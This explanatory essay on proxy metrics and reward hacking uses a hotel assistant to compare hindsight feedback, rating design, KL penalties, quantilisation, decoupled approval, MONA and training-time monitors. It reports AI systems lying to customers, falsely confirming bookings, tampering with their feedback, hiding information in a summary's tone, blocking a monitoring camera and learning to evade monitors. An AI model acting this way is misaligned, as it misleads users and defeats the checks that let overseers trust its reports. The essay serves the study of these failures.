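The hotel with ten staff hours to divide shows the difference. If its form covers only courtesy, maximising the score gives guests a value of 3.16 instead of the best possible 13.04, so Minimal Balance holds. If the hotel currently splits its hours evenly, for a value of 11.18, Actual Balance holds too, and maximising the score would leave guests worse off than they are today. But a nearly idle hotel that spends 15 minutes on each task provides a value of only 2.5, and maximising the courtesy score would improve on that even if the hotel made no repairs.

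Neth's argument assumes a true value separate from the proxy, which the contented guest disputes. But it requires little agreement about what that value is. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of outcomes, even an incomplete one. A hedonist and a believer in objective goods can each use their own ranking, and if both rank a hotel without repairs below today's hotel, the conclusion holds for both. It fails only for someone who thinks nothing outside the score matters. The result concerns the long run, so a manager can't use it to judge whether next month's push for better ratings will do harm.

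### Concealment and pressure

The contented guest objected to other people overriding her judgement. But the assistant had already interfered with it by not telling her about the third floor, so she accepted a cold room without knowing she could have had a warm one. Anyone who opposes paternalism because people should decide for themselves has the same reason to oppose withholding that information.

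A hedonist cares about how the night felt, not who decided, and might approve of a lie that made it more pleasant. But a hedonist still needs accurate ratings of how guests felt, and ratings become less accurate when an employee pleads for a 10 or an assistant keeps asking until the guest gives in. On any of the four accounts, pressuring the guest makes the rating worse evidence. The hotel can check for both lies and pressure without a theory of well-being, by comparing what the assistant told the guest with what the records contained and by reading how it asked for the score.

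Once the assistant has mentioned the free room and left her to fill in the form on her own, the theories diverge again. She may stay where she is because she likes cold air, because packing is a nuisance, or because she learned over thirty years not to expect better. Only the last reason would trouble Nussbaum, and the hotel probably can't tell which it is. It can make clear that moving is free and no trouble to anyone, then leave the decision to her.

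## What can be measured besides immediate approval?

A hotel can learn more than it does from a score at check-out while still letting guests judge their own stays. It can ask later, ask different guests, word the question differently, or record things that guests never report. Each change corrects a particular fault in the score, but the staff or the assistant can game the new measure too.

### Asking after the outcome

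A guest who rates her taxi booking at check-out, before she reaches the roadworks, gives an immediate rating. If she rates it after seeing how it turned out, she gives a hindsight rating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared the two as training signals for an AI shopping assistant in *RLHS*.

In their simulated shop, a customer chose among three versions of a product, such as a television, or bought nothing. The assistant could see the price and eight features of each, while the customer had to ask about the features and sometimes the price. She had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution (a very sharp picture), and in some scenarios also wanted the lowest price. The researchers scored the outcome by its true utility, U:

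- U = 0 if she buys nothing
- U = −1 if she buys a product that lacks what she required
- otherwise, U = lowest price of any suitable product / price she paid

In one scenario, two televisions, priced at $1,438 and $1,860, had 8K resolution. Buying the first was worth 1 and buying the second 0.77. The listing for a third, at $1,010, didn't specify the resolution. The assistant trained on immediate feedback told the customer that the third also had 8K, and she bought it. The assistant trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 set.

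Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and supplied the feedback. It talked to two shops' assistants and picked the service it found more satisfying. In the hindsight version, the researchers showed it a simulation of what happened after the purchase before it chose. They collected 11,000 of these choices and trained small Llama models on them. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. One model ended with an average satisfaction rating of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, and a utility of −0.71. The same model trained with hindsight had a rating of 0.41 and a utility of 0.18.

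Liang and colleagues then tested two trained assistants with 200 people, each of whom shopped in one of ten scenarios. After deciding whether to buy, people rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

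| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that compared the assistants by immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference, and might have picked the one that left people worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing.

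The experiment's conditions favored hindsight ratings more than a hotel's would. The researchers gave each person a requirement and later told buyers whether the product met it, whereas a hotel guest rarely learns so clearly whether her stay met her needs. Participants did not spend their own money. The training feedback also came from a model, though in a separate check the model favored the same shop as the majority of participants in each of the ten scenarios.

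A hotel also has to decide how long to wait. Liang and colleagues derive a limit on the error for consequences that matter less the later they come. Suppose each day's outcome is worth between 0 and 1 and counts 10% less than the previous day's, so that the total can't exceed 10. If the hotel judges two assistants by the outcomes up to day N, the measured difference between them is off by at most:

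0.9^(N+1) / (1 − 0.9)

This is 3.1 points at 10 days and 0.4 at 30 days. By day 30, though, fewer guests will probably answer, and some will have forgotten which taxi the assistant booked.

### Why a poor simulator can still help

Simulating how a purchase will turn out avoids waiting for the real result, but simulators make mistakes. Liang and colleagues argue that these mistakes do less damage than a customer's own wrong guesses, because the simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the assistant told her. An assistant can persuade a customer to make an optimistic guess.

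Suppose a guest would give a booking a 9 if it gets her to the station on time and a 2 if it doesn't, and the simulator shows her the wrong outcome 30% of the time. A good booking then averages 6.9 and a bad one 4.1. The 2.8-point gap is smaller than the true gap of 7, but the good booking still scores higher, and the assistant gains nothing by praising a bad one. If the simulator were wrong half the time, the gap would vanish, and if it were wrong more often than that, training would favour bad bookings.

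To test a weaker simulator, Liang and colleagues used the shopping assistant's own model as the simulator, which is about a tenth the size of the original. Utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still well above the −0.71 for immediate feedback.

The argument depends on keeping the assistant's claims out of the simulation. If the simulator's input includes "the road will be clear", it may predict a clear road. The simulator can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the assistant's claims. If it has no information about the roadworks, it will show every 8:30 taxi arriving on time, and training will then favour those taxis even if the assistant is honest about them.

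Feedback given in hindsight can also miss alternatives the user never saw. In one of Liang and colleagues' scenarios, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and suitable ones were available at $770 and $950. The hindsight-trained assistant mentioned only the $950 one, and she bought it. The simulated outcome could show her that the racks were adjustable, but not that a cheaper suitable machine existed. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of training might still reward an assistant for concealing prices. They also expect simple simulations to work less well when consequences unfold over many stages.

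### Reaching guests who stay silent

A later survey doesn't help much if only satisfied guests answer it. The hotel can at least survey a random sample of all stays instead of choosing whom to ask. Someone other than the front desk should draw the sample after check-out, so that staff can't leave out angry guests or give the selected guests special treatment.

Guests can still choose not to answer. Suppose the hotel samples 100 guests and 30 reply, with an average of 8.5 out of 10. Because the other 70 could have given anything from 0 to 10, the true average for the sample could be anywhere from 2.55 to 9.55. If the hotel then telephones 14 of the 70, chosen at random, and they average 6.5, it can estimate the overall average as 0.3 × 8.5 + 0.7 × 6.5 = 7.1. These 14 calls are more useful here than hundreds of extra forms from guests who readily fill them in. But the estimate fails if the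 caller gives up on guests who are hard to reach or presses them to give a 10.

Airbnb, a website for booking stays in other people's homes, tried paying guests who hadn't left reviews. *More Reviews May Not Help* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2021) analyses the experiment, which ran from 2014 to 2016 and covered about 655,000 listings that had no reviews. If a guest hadn't written a review after about eight or nine days, Airbnb sent a reminder. For a randomly chosen half of the listings, the reminder also offered a $25 coupon for a review.

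The coupon raised the share of these guests who wrote a review from 24% to 37%, and lowered the average rating from 4.48 to 4.41 stars. If it didn't change the ratings from guests who would have reviewed anyway, the extra reviews averaged about 4.3 stars, so the coupon brought in more people with mediocre stays. Even with the coupon, stays that led to a customer service complaint were less likely than others to get a review, so the reviews still missed many bad stays.

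The extra reviews didn't help later guests choose better, either. Complaints about their stays were no less common, and they spent slightly fewer nights on Airbnb over the following year (0.08 fewer, on an average of 5.6). Fradkin and Holtz note that most listings would soon have got a review anyway. Airbnb also showed a listing's star rating only after it had three ratings, and rounded it to the nearest half star. A hotel manager who reads every comment might learn more from the same reviews. It would be better for someone outside the hotel to offer the coupon, though, because guests may repay a gift from the business they are rating with a kinder review.

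Some guests keep quiet because they fear how the host will respond. Airbnb hosts also review their guests, so Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2018), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, tested hiding each review until both sides had submitted theirs. People wrote more reviews, retaliated less and returned fewer favours, and ratings fell. Holtz and Fradkin also report that the reviews contained more negative feedback. The change had no detectable effect on adverse selection, in which poor listings get bookings because guests can't tell them from good ones.

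Both experiments made the ratings look more honest without measurably improving anyone's stay. Fradkin writes in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Platform Papers) that looking only at the reviews might have led the researchers to conclude wrongly that the changes greatly benefited the platform. A hotel that redesigns its survey should also check whether it makes better decisions, for example whether it now finds and repairs more faults.

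### Changing what the top mark means

When nearly everyone gives five stars, the hotel can change the wording of the scale. In *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, Garg and Johari (2018) analysed a randomised trial in which an online labour market added a question to its feedback form. Scales whose verbal labels leaned positive greatly reduced rating inflation and gave much more information about sellers' quality.

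A hotel's version might run from "poor" through "good", "very good" and "excellent" to "the best hotel I have stayed in". A guest who liked the porter can tick "very good" without feeling she has hurt him, and few people can honestly tick the top box for every hotel.

Suppose 90% of guests at a quiet hotel and 85% at a noisy one give five stars on the old scale, while 40% and 20% would tick the top box on the new one. A chain would need about 350 ratings from each hotel on the old scale, and about 40 on the new one, for the difference to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

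New wording doesn't remove the pressure that inflated the old scale. The private ratings that Filippas and colleagues studied began to rise as soon as the platform published them, and guests could likewise start choosing "the best hotel I have stayed in" more often if a porter's bonus depended on it. Guests also can't report facts they don't have, however the question is worded.

### Records that don't depend on a rating

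Besides guest approval, a hotel needs to measure verified resolution, which means that someone who had no part in repairing a shower runs it and notes whether the water is hot. Closing a complaint shows only that somebody stopped working on it. Staff could avoid the check by logging the complaint as "advice given", so the checker should draw cases from all complaints, including those that ended in an apology or a voucher.

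Repeat contacts are easier to count. If a guest writes again about the same shower within two days, the first answer probably didn't solve the problem. Counting repeat contacts exposes an assistant that closes cases too early, but it also rewards a hotel for making the second contact difficult. The woman who gave up on her smart lock's hotline and paid a locksmith would have counted as having no repeat contact.

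A shop can count returned products and a hotel can count returning guests, much as Fradkin and Holtz counted later nights on Airbnb. Returning a product or going back to a hotel takes some effort, so these counts are harder to dismiss than a bad mark on a form. But a shop can reduce returns by requiring a long form, and guests may go back to a bad hotel because it is the only one near the hospital. People on a once-in-a-lifetime trip won't come back even if they liked the hotel.

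A mystery shopper poses as a customer and already knows the right answer. A chain could disconnect the booking system for one test guest and see whether the assistant admits that the booking failed. Detecting rare failures takes many such tests. If an assistant misleads 2% of guests at random, 50 test conversations have a 64% chance of including at least one misled guest, and 150 have a 95% chance. If it misleads only guests who seem gullible, as the model trained by Williams and colleagues did, even 150 sceptical test guests could find nothing, so some test guests have to resemble those most at risk.

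Mystery shoppers and inspectors should gain nothing from a good result. An inspector who reports to the hotel's manager has a reason not to look too closely, a problem Goodhart noticed among authorities that set targets. The chain could instead send someone from another city who reports to the owners. Over time the hotel may still learn the inspector's checklist and neglect whatever isn't on it, so the checklist and the inspection dates have to vary.

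### Complaints per hundred faults

An independent inspection can also show whether there are few complaints because faults are rare or because people have no way to complain. Suppose inspections find that faults affected 200 stays at a hotel in one month, and guests made 80 complaints about them. The table shows four possible outcomes for the next month.

| What the hotel does | Stays with a fault | Complaints | Complaints per 100 faults |
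|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 200 | 80 | 40 |
| Repairs half the faults | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Hides the complaints button | 200 | 40 | 20 |
| Repairs half the faults and makes complaining easier | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Only makes complaining easier | 200 | 120 | 60 |

If complaints are the only measure, the hotel that repairs half the faults looks the same as the one that hides the button. The hotel that repairs the faults while inviting complaints looks worse than both. The last hotel looks worst, although its rooms are no worse than before and its manager now learns of 40 more faults.

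The ratio of complaints to faults can also fall without the hotel discouraging complaints. If it repairs the serious faults first, guests may not bother to report what remains, such as a dripping tap, so the hotel should compare faults of similar severity. It also has to inspect enough rooms. If 50 random inspections find 10 faults, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%, so 50 more wouldn't reliably show whether the faults had halved. The fault count has to come from somewhere other than the complaints log, because otherwise hiding the complaint button would lower both numbers.

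### Does the proxy predict the outcome?

Inspections and follow-up calls are expensive, so a chain may want to know when it can rely on a quick score instead. It can look back at earlier trials in which it measured both the score and the long-term outcome. Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, combines three such checks into a reliability score, R:

R = 0.6 × (ρ + 1)/2 + 0.2 × DA + 0.2 × (1 − FR)

Here ρ is the correlation across past trials between a change's effect on the proxy and its effect on the long-term outcome. Directional accuracy (DA) is the share of trials in which both effects had the same sign. The fragility rate (FR) is the share of customer groups in which the proxy moved in the opposite direction to the overall long-term effect.

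Suppose a hotel chain has tried 20 changes to its assistant and recorded how each affected check-out ratings and the number of guests who returned within a year. The correlation between the two effects is 0.6, and they had the same sign in 18 trials. The chain divided guests into three groups in each trial, and ratings moved the wrong way in 12 of the 60 cases. R is then 0.48 + 0.18 + 0.16 = 0.82.

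Amudala tested the method on two public datasets, one with about 14 million observations from advertising and one with about 7,000 users of a video platform. He divided them into 80 simulated experiments. The best proxies scored 0.80 for advertising and 0.62 for video. Decisions based on these proxies matched decisions based on the long-term outcome 98.4% of the time, averaged over the two datasets.

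That agreement is weak evidence for PROXIMA because nearly every simulated change improved the long-term outcome, including all 50 in the advertising data and 29 of the 30 in the video data. Approving every change would also have been right 98.4% of the time. PROXIMA and a plain correlation selected the same proxies and produced identical results.

Another problem with the fragility rate is that it compares a group's proxy with the long-term effect on everybody, not on that group. If a change helps most guests but harms light sleepers, whose ratings correctly fall, the formula counts those ratings as misleading. Amudala chose this comparison because a manager makes a single decision for all customers. The rate is still useful as a prompt to look at groups like the light sleepers.

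Real trials provide better evidence. Amudala cites an analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix, in which predictions from the first 14 days were consistent with results at 63 days 95% of the time. Of the changes that the predictions favoured launching, 79% were worth launching. Netflix used a surrogate index, which combines several short-term measures to predict a long-term one. The method assumes that a change affects the long-term outcome only through those measures. Giving people a glass of wine before the survey breaks that assumption if it raises their ratings without affecting whether they come back.

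### Why a passed test can expire

All of these tests use changes that people have tried. An optimiser looks for whatever raises the proxy most, which may be a change nobody has tried. The hotel with ten staff hours to divide would have passed any such test on its even splits, and then served its guests worse when it moved to an uneven one.

Liang and colleagues' study with people contains a hint of the same effect. Immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the assistant trained with hindsight, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the one trained on immediate feedback. A developer who validated the ratings on the first assistant would have been wrong to trust them on the second.

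A warning measure can stop working even if a system is never rewarded for it directly. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model to answer yes-or-no legal questions but rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. They also tracked a separate score meant to warn them when answers merely looked lawyerly, but it used the same three features and depended almost entirely on length. Training raised this score from 0.84 to 0.98 out of 1. Nearly every answer then scored alike, so the score could no longer help separate right answers from wrong ones. Meanwhile, accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because the model stopped stating an answer. It may simply have run out of space, since its replies had grown to fill the length limit. The researchers also trained only one model, once. The flaw in the warning score doesn't depend on why accuracy fell. Sahoo and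 Shenk conclude that a check has to be structurally independent of the proxy it monitors.

For the hotel, that means using inspections and test bookings to check an assistant trained on ratings, and repeating the checks after each round of training. Amudala likewise recommends revalidating proxies over time and continuing to measure the long-term outcome. Even an independent check becomes less reliable if the developer trains twenty versions of the assistant and launches the one that scores best on it, because part of that score will come from luck or from gaps in the inspector's list. The chain would need new inspections that weren't used in the selection to find out how good the chosen version is.

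## How can the optimiser be changed?

Inspections and test bookings can show that ratings have gone wrong, but they are too slow and expensive to supply the many thousands of judgements needed for training. The training reward will therefore probably remain an imperfect score, but a developer can still change how the training algorithm optimises it.

The following failure is a useful test of each remedy. A guest asks an assistant for a taxi. The booking tool returns an error that she can't see, and the assistant writes "your booking is confirmed". She rates the conversation before she finds out that the booking failed. Suppose the reward model gives this reply an 8 and an honest report of the error a 4.

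### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop optimising before the assistant starts to get worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), which studies methods that choose among a model's answers, calls the best stopping point the hacking threshold. As optimisation of the score becomes stronger, the true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. If it has a single peak, anyone who can measure the true reward can find that peak with a manageable search.

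When a system chooses the top-scoring answer from a set of candidates, the results can peak at a small number of candidates. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which the preference labels contained 25% noise, about as much as human annotators disagree in practice. The results got worse with more than 16 candidates.

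The hotel's developer could save a copy of the assistant after every round of training, test each copy on bookings with a broken tool, and keep the last one before the results decline. This wouldn't change the scoring, so a false confirmation would still earn an 8, and the developer would lose any improvements from later rounds. It also works only if the tests include the right failure and are run often enough, since the simulated booking assistant trained by Williams and colleagues turned harmful within a few rounds.

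Maier and colleagues call for a limit on optimisation that wouldn't depend on finding the peak. A developer could stop early enough to leave a safety margin, or use a model with too little capacity to be optimised further. Maier and colleagues don't say how large the margin should be, and they argue for the limit without testing it. They mainly fear a capable system that resists correction once its goals have gone wrong. A hotel can restore last week's version of its assistant, so it has less reason to give up useful training for a fixed margin.

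### Staying close to a trusted policy

Instead of stopping, the developer can charge the assistant for moving away from behaviour that people already trust. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, write the standard objective in this form:

maximise: average of R(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a guest's message, y is the assistant's reply, and R(x, y) is the reward model's score. π is the policy in training, and π₀ is the trusted policy, usually the model as it was before this stage. KL(π ‖ π₀) is their KL divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the replies that π gives. It is zero if the two behave identically, and it grows as π more often gives replies that π₀ would rarely give. β is the penalty for each unit of divergence.

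*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, shows what the best policy under this objective does with any two outputs, A and B:

π(A) / π(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) × e^((R(A) − R(B)) / β)

Suppose that after a failed booking, the trusted assistant reports the error 99 times for every false confirmation, and the false confirmation scores 4 points more. The trained assistant then gives the false confirmation in about 3% of these cases with a penalty weight of β = 4, 36% with β = 1, and 97% with β = 0.5. The penalty makes false confirmations rarer but can't rule them out if the trusted assistant ever gives them. If the trusted assistant is equally likely to give either of two replies, the score alone determines which one the trained assistant favours.

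A high β also holds back improvements. If the trusted assistant seldom suggests the taxi rank to a guest, and that reply scores 4 points more than the usual one, the same arithmetic applies. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) explains that the penalty is needed because neither the trusted model nor the reward model is perfect. Choosing β means deciding which of the two to rely on more when they disagree.

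Training can fail quickly without any such restraint. In *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), a model had to combine four numbers to reach a target. When the researchers removed both the KL penalty and a limit on unlikely words, true performance soon dropped to zero, while the reward model scored calculations that reached 22 instead of the target of 24 fairly highly. Even so, the developers of some recent models leave the penalty out, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). The penalty offers little protection if the reward model's errors have heavy tails.

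### Choosing at random from the better replies

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different limit called quantilisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a system told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser takes the actions that trusted people would choose, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top fraction q, rather than searching for the highest-scoring action.

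If the hotel sets q at 10%, the assistant gives one of the top tenth of the replies that good staff would write. It can't give any reply more than ten times as often as they do, or 1/q times in general. If staff never wrongly confirm a failed booking, the assistant never does either, and if they wrongly confirm one in 1,000, it does so for at most one in 100, however high the reward model scores the reply.

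Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out Taylor's guarantee. If the score never understates how good a reply is, then:

true value ≥ average score of the top fraction − k/q

where k is the most by which the score overstates the staff's own replies, on average. Suppose k is 0.1, staff replies score 7 on average, and the top tenth score 9. The quantiliser is then worth at least 9 − 1 = 8. If the hotel becomes greedier and picks from the top hundredth, which score 9.5, the guarantee falls to 9.5 − 10 = −0.5.

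Hotel ratings violate the condition, though, because guests give low ratings to honest bad news. Carey extends the guarantee to scores that understate replies by up to c, but this lowers it by a further c(1 − q)/q. If c is half a point, the guarantee for the top tenth drops from 8 to 3.5, below the 6.9 guaranteed by imitating the hotel's staff. If the score can understate replies by any amount, imitation is the only strategy with a guarantee.

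Carey also tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks, with people's play as the trusted behaviour. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward but the score measured how far it leaned, so a robot trained to maximise the score leaned over and fell. The quantilisers did better than the maximiser in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, at the strictest setting. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task to meet the condition for the guarantee.

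### Doubting the score

A developer can also make the assistant treat a high score with suspicion. One way is to train several reward models on the same ratings, an ensemble, and subtract their disagreement from their average:

cautious score = average score − λ × disagreement

where λ sets the degree of caution. Suppose five reward models give a rambling full-page reply 9, 8, 3, 2 and 8. The average is 6 and the standard deviation 2.9, so with λ = 1 the cautious score is 3.1. A short, useful reply that gets 6, 6, 5, 6 and 7 has the same average but keeps a cautious score of 5.4.

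All five models give the false confirmation an 8. They were trained on ratings from guests who couldn't see the tool's error, so they share the mistake, and disagreement between them can't reveal it. An ensemble helps with errors that vary between models, which are most likely for unusual replies. Beigi and colleagues add that ensembles can take a lot of compute for large language models.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the same principle by subtracting a penalty that is larger for less typical replies. Its tests use maths and reasoning questions, which have checkable answers. In a hotel, the penalty would also count against good but unusual replies, and a false confirmation might look typical if the assistant had been lying for a while.

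Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, puts the doubt in a different place. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, describe it as using the stated reward as evidence about the true one. In outline this is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | chosen score) ∝ P(chosen score | goal) × P(goal)

The developer chose guest ratings while the booking system was working. That would have been sensible whether the hotel wanted pleased guests or wanted guests to catch their trains, so the choice doesn't show which goal is the true one. If only pleasing the guest matters, the false confirmation is worth 8. If catching the train matters, it might be worth −10. The honest report is worth 4 in both cases. With equal weight on each goal, the false confirmation averages −1, so the honest report is better. The honest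 report is better whenever catching the train has more than about 22% of the weight.

This blocks the false confirmation only if somebody put the second goal on the list. It also needs accurate uncertainty estimates, which Uesato and colleagues call a key difficulty with neural networks.

### Removing the reward for influencing the guest

Sending a guest a glass of wine just before the survey works because it improves the rating of whatever the assistant has just done. Uesato and colleagues' method, decoupled approval, separates the action the assistant takes from the action that is rated. At each step, the assistant draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and training uses only that rating.

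Suppose a supervisor would honestly rate a repair 6 and the wine 3, but sending the wine adds 4 to any rating given in the next hour. Under ordinary training, the supervisor rates the action the assistant took, so the wine gets 7 and the repair gets 6. Under decoupled training, the supervisor rates an action chosen independently of the one taken. If the assistant sends the wine half the time, the wine's effect adds an average of 2 to the rating of either action. The repair then averages 8 and the wine 5, which preserves the true gap of 3 points.

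The proof assumes that the distortion adds the same amount to the rating of every action. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, since some actions specifically raise their own ratings. They also assume that the supervisor's approval is accurate, which is not true of the false confirmation. A guest who reads "your booking is confirmed" as a proposed reply will approve of it, just as she would if she received it. The supervisor therefore has to be someone who can see the tool's output. A reply that nobody sent is also harder to judge, because the supervisor has to imagine what would have followed.

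In a test of the method, an agent collected apples in a 3D game. The game stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent tampered with its feedback in 78% of episodes and collected almost no apples. The two decoupled versions tampered in 6% and 12% of episodes and did nearly as well as an agent whose feedback could not be altered. That agent also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes.

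However, most of the improvement came from learning from approval of each action, not from decoupling. Agents that learned this way without decoupling tampered in 18% and 26% of episodes. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment provides little evidence about fallible human supervisors.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, leave the feedback alone and change what the assistant gets credit for. The developer marks part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what it should be and easy to manipulate. A person's political beliefs are one example, and a guest's expectations could be another. The method then scores each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have after some default action:

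value of action a = U(a, Z(default))

where U is the total reward and Z the delicate part.

The guest in the cold room would give 3 stars instead of 2 if the assistant either had the heating repaired or persuaded her to expect less. If the default is to say nothing about old buildings, the calculation uses her original expectation, whatever the assistant tells her. A repair still earns 3 stars, while persuasion earns 2, the same as doing nothing. But correcting a guest who misread the listing also earns no extra stars, because it too works by changing what she expects.

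If the hotel marks the guest's beliefs about her booking as delicate, the assistant gains no reward from a false confirmation, because the only benefit came from what she believed. It also gains no reward from informing her honestly, so the hotel must give it another reason to do so. The assistant may still change her beliefs as a side effect, which is safe only if they are robust to influence that isn't aimed at them. Except for effects within a single step, experiments can't show how much of the reward came through her beliefs, so the developer needs a causal model of the guest, which would be hard for a hotel to build.

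### Looking only one step ahead

Some ways of raising a rating take several steps. In the earlier example of a five-night stay, the assistant lectures the guest on cold air the first night, which she hates, and collects high marks on the other four. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes those later marks back to the lecture. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to stop passing them back. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval:

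ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + supervisor's approval

The supervisor rates how useful each step seems for the rest of the stay before its results are known. The assistant can still learn to plan, but only in ways that make sense to the supervisor. On the first night, the lecture earns 0 from the guest, plus whatever approval the supervisor gives it, thinking the guest came for a warm room.

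The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. Under MONA, it earned a lower reward but wrote better programs, as judged by separate tests. In the second, a model had to remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application and then decide on the loan from its own summary. Under ordinary training, it learned to signal the nationality through the summary's tone, which it did not do under MONA. The third was a grid game in which an agent could block the camera that monitored it.

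MONA can't stop the false confirmation, because the lie takes a single step and the guest likes it immediately. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say the same about sycophancy in general, and recommend combining MONA with other methods. As with decoupled approval, the system is no longer rewarded for the lie if the supervisor can see the error.

Approval in advance also conflicts with hindsight ratings. When the researchers based the approval on a simulation of what happened next, the loan model went back to hiding nationality. Next-day ratings would expose the false booking, but they would also reward any longer scheme that left guests happy the next day. Approval in advance would not reward such schemes, but it would not expose the false booking either. A hotel could use next-day findings to check the assistant without training on them, which avoids the conflict but gives up some of the benefit.

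By design, MONA also gives up good plans that the supervisor doesn't understand. In January 2025 its developers thought that the systems of the time probably didn't need it, because those systems could do only limited damage. That may no longer be true of the most capable agents. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, note that reward hacking has been suggested as one explanation for why OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face this year. A hotel assistant that only writes messages and books taxis is closer to the systems MONA's developers had in mind.

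### Rules that no rating can outweigh

A penalty for lying puts a price on it. If a false confirmation gains 4 points and the penalty is 3, the assistant does best by lying. A constraint instead sets a ceiling and maximises the score only among policies that stay below it. Beigi and colleagues describe a way to train with one, in which the penalty λ adjusts itself after each round:

new λ = max(0, λ + α × (measured rate − ceiling))

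Suppose the assistant falsely confirms 5% of failed bookings, the ceiling is 1%, and α is 10. The penalty rises by 0.4 a round, from 3 to 3.4, 3.8 and then 4.2, at which point it outweighs the gain from lying. If the rate drops below the ceiling, the penalty falls. This method still tolerates some lies and depends on somebody measuring the rate correctly.

The hotel can do better by taking the decision to confirm a booking away from the assistant. The app could display a confirmation only when the booking system returns a reference number, and block any message that claims a booking without one. A false confirmation could then no longer improve the assistant's rating, because the guest would never see it. The block would barely reduce the assistant's usefulness, since an honest assistant never needs to send such a message.

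A rule prevents only the behaviour it names. When Williams and colleagues used a judge to filter out lies about bookings, the model learned to talk users out of booking. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues consider it sensible to bar a system from high-risk actions, but think this works only where people know which actions those are and few routes lead to the same result. Confirming a booking meets these conditions, but misleading a guest doesn't, because there are countless ways to do it.

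A guaranteed route to a human helps with failures that nobody wrote a rule for. The phone could always show a button that rings the front desk, and the assistant would be unable to hide the button, delay the call or answer it in the desk's place. The woman locked out by her smart lock would have reached somebody. But a guest who believes her taxi is coming has no reason to press the button until the taxi fails to arrive. Answering calls also takes up staff time, and a manager judged on how few enquiries reach the desk would be tempted to leave them unanswered.

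### Catching the problem during training

The developer can also run a monitor that looks for reward hacking during training and penalises or discards what it finds. Wong and colleagues studied this with a small model, Qwen3-4B. In one setting, patients asked medical questions and suggested a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The model became more sycophantic even though it earned 1 point for matching a doctor's answer and only half a point for agreeing with a patient who was wrong.

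Monitors that were accurate before training often performed poorly during it because the model learned to evade them. In a coding task, simulated monitors whose mistakes were random did better than real ones of similar or higher accuracy, because a real monitor's mistakes follow a pattern that training can find. Weak penalties had little effect, while strong ones increased the incentive to evade the monitor instead of behaving well.

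With better-designed monitoring, sycophancy in the medical chat fell to about the level of a model trained without the faulty reward, with little or no loss of correct answers. Results were less consistent in the third setting, biography writing. Wong and colleagues stress that no method fully removed reward hacking without affecting performance, and that larger models might evade monitors in more sophisticated ways.

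Beigi and colleagues look for reward hacking after training. They compare a model's replies with those of its earlier version, infer what reward would explain the change, and break that reward into separate features. They suspect the features that are unusually strong in known examples of hacking, and further training can then remove or penalise them. They report accurate detection and little loss of ability. But their tests covered faults such as padded answers and needless refusals, not lies about a booking tool. The method also needs examples of the hacking it is meant to detect.

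A monitor that can read the booking tool's output should catch most false confirmations. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, because the misbehaviour that survives is harder to detect. In the apple game, an agent that lost reward whenever a detector noticed tampering still tampered in 84% of episodes. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to release a system. The hotel could keep one set of dummy bookings out of training for this check.

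### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Would it stop the false confirmation? | Cost in useful performance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Too much pressure on the score | Only if tests catch it in time | Loses later improvements | Fairly good, mostly with stand-ins for true reward |
| KL penalty | Drift from trusted behaviour | No, but makes it rarer | Holds back good changes too | Fairly good, with known exceptions |
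| Quantilisation | Extreme, high-scoring actions | Caps how often it happens | Stays near the staff's level | Proof with a narrow condition; mixed results in three simulations |
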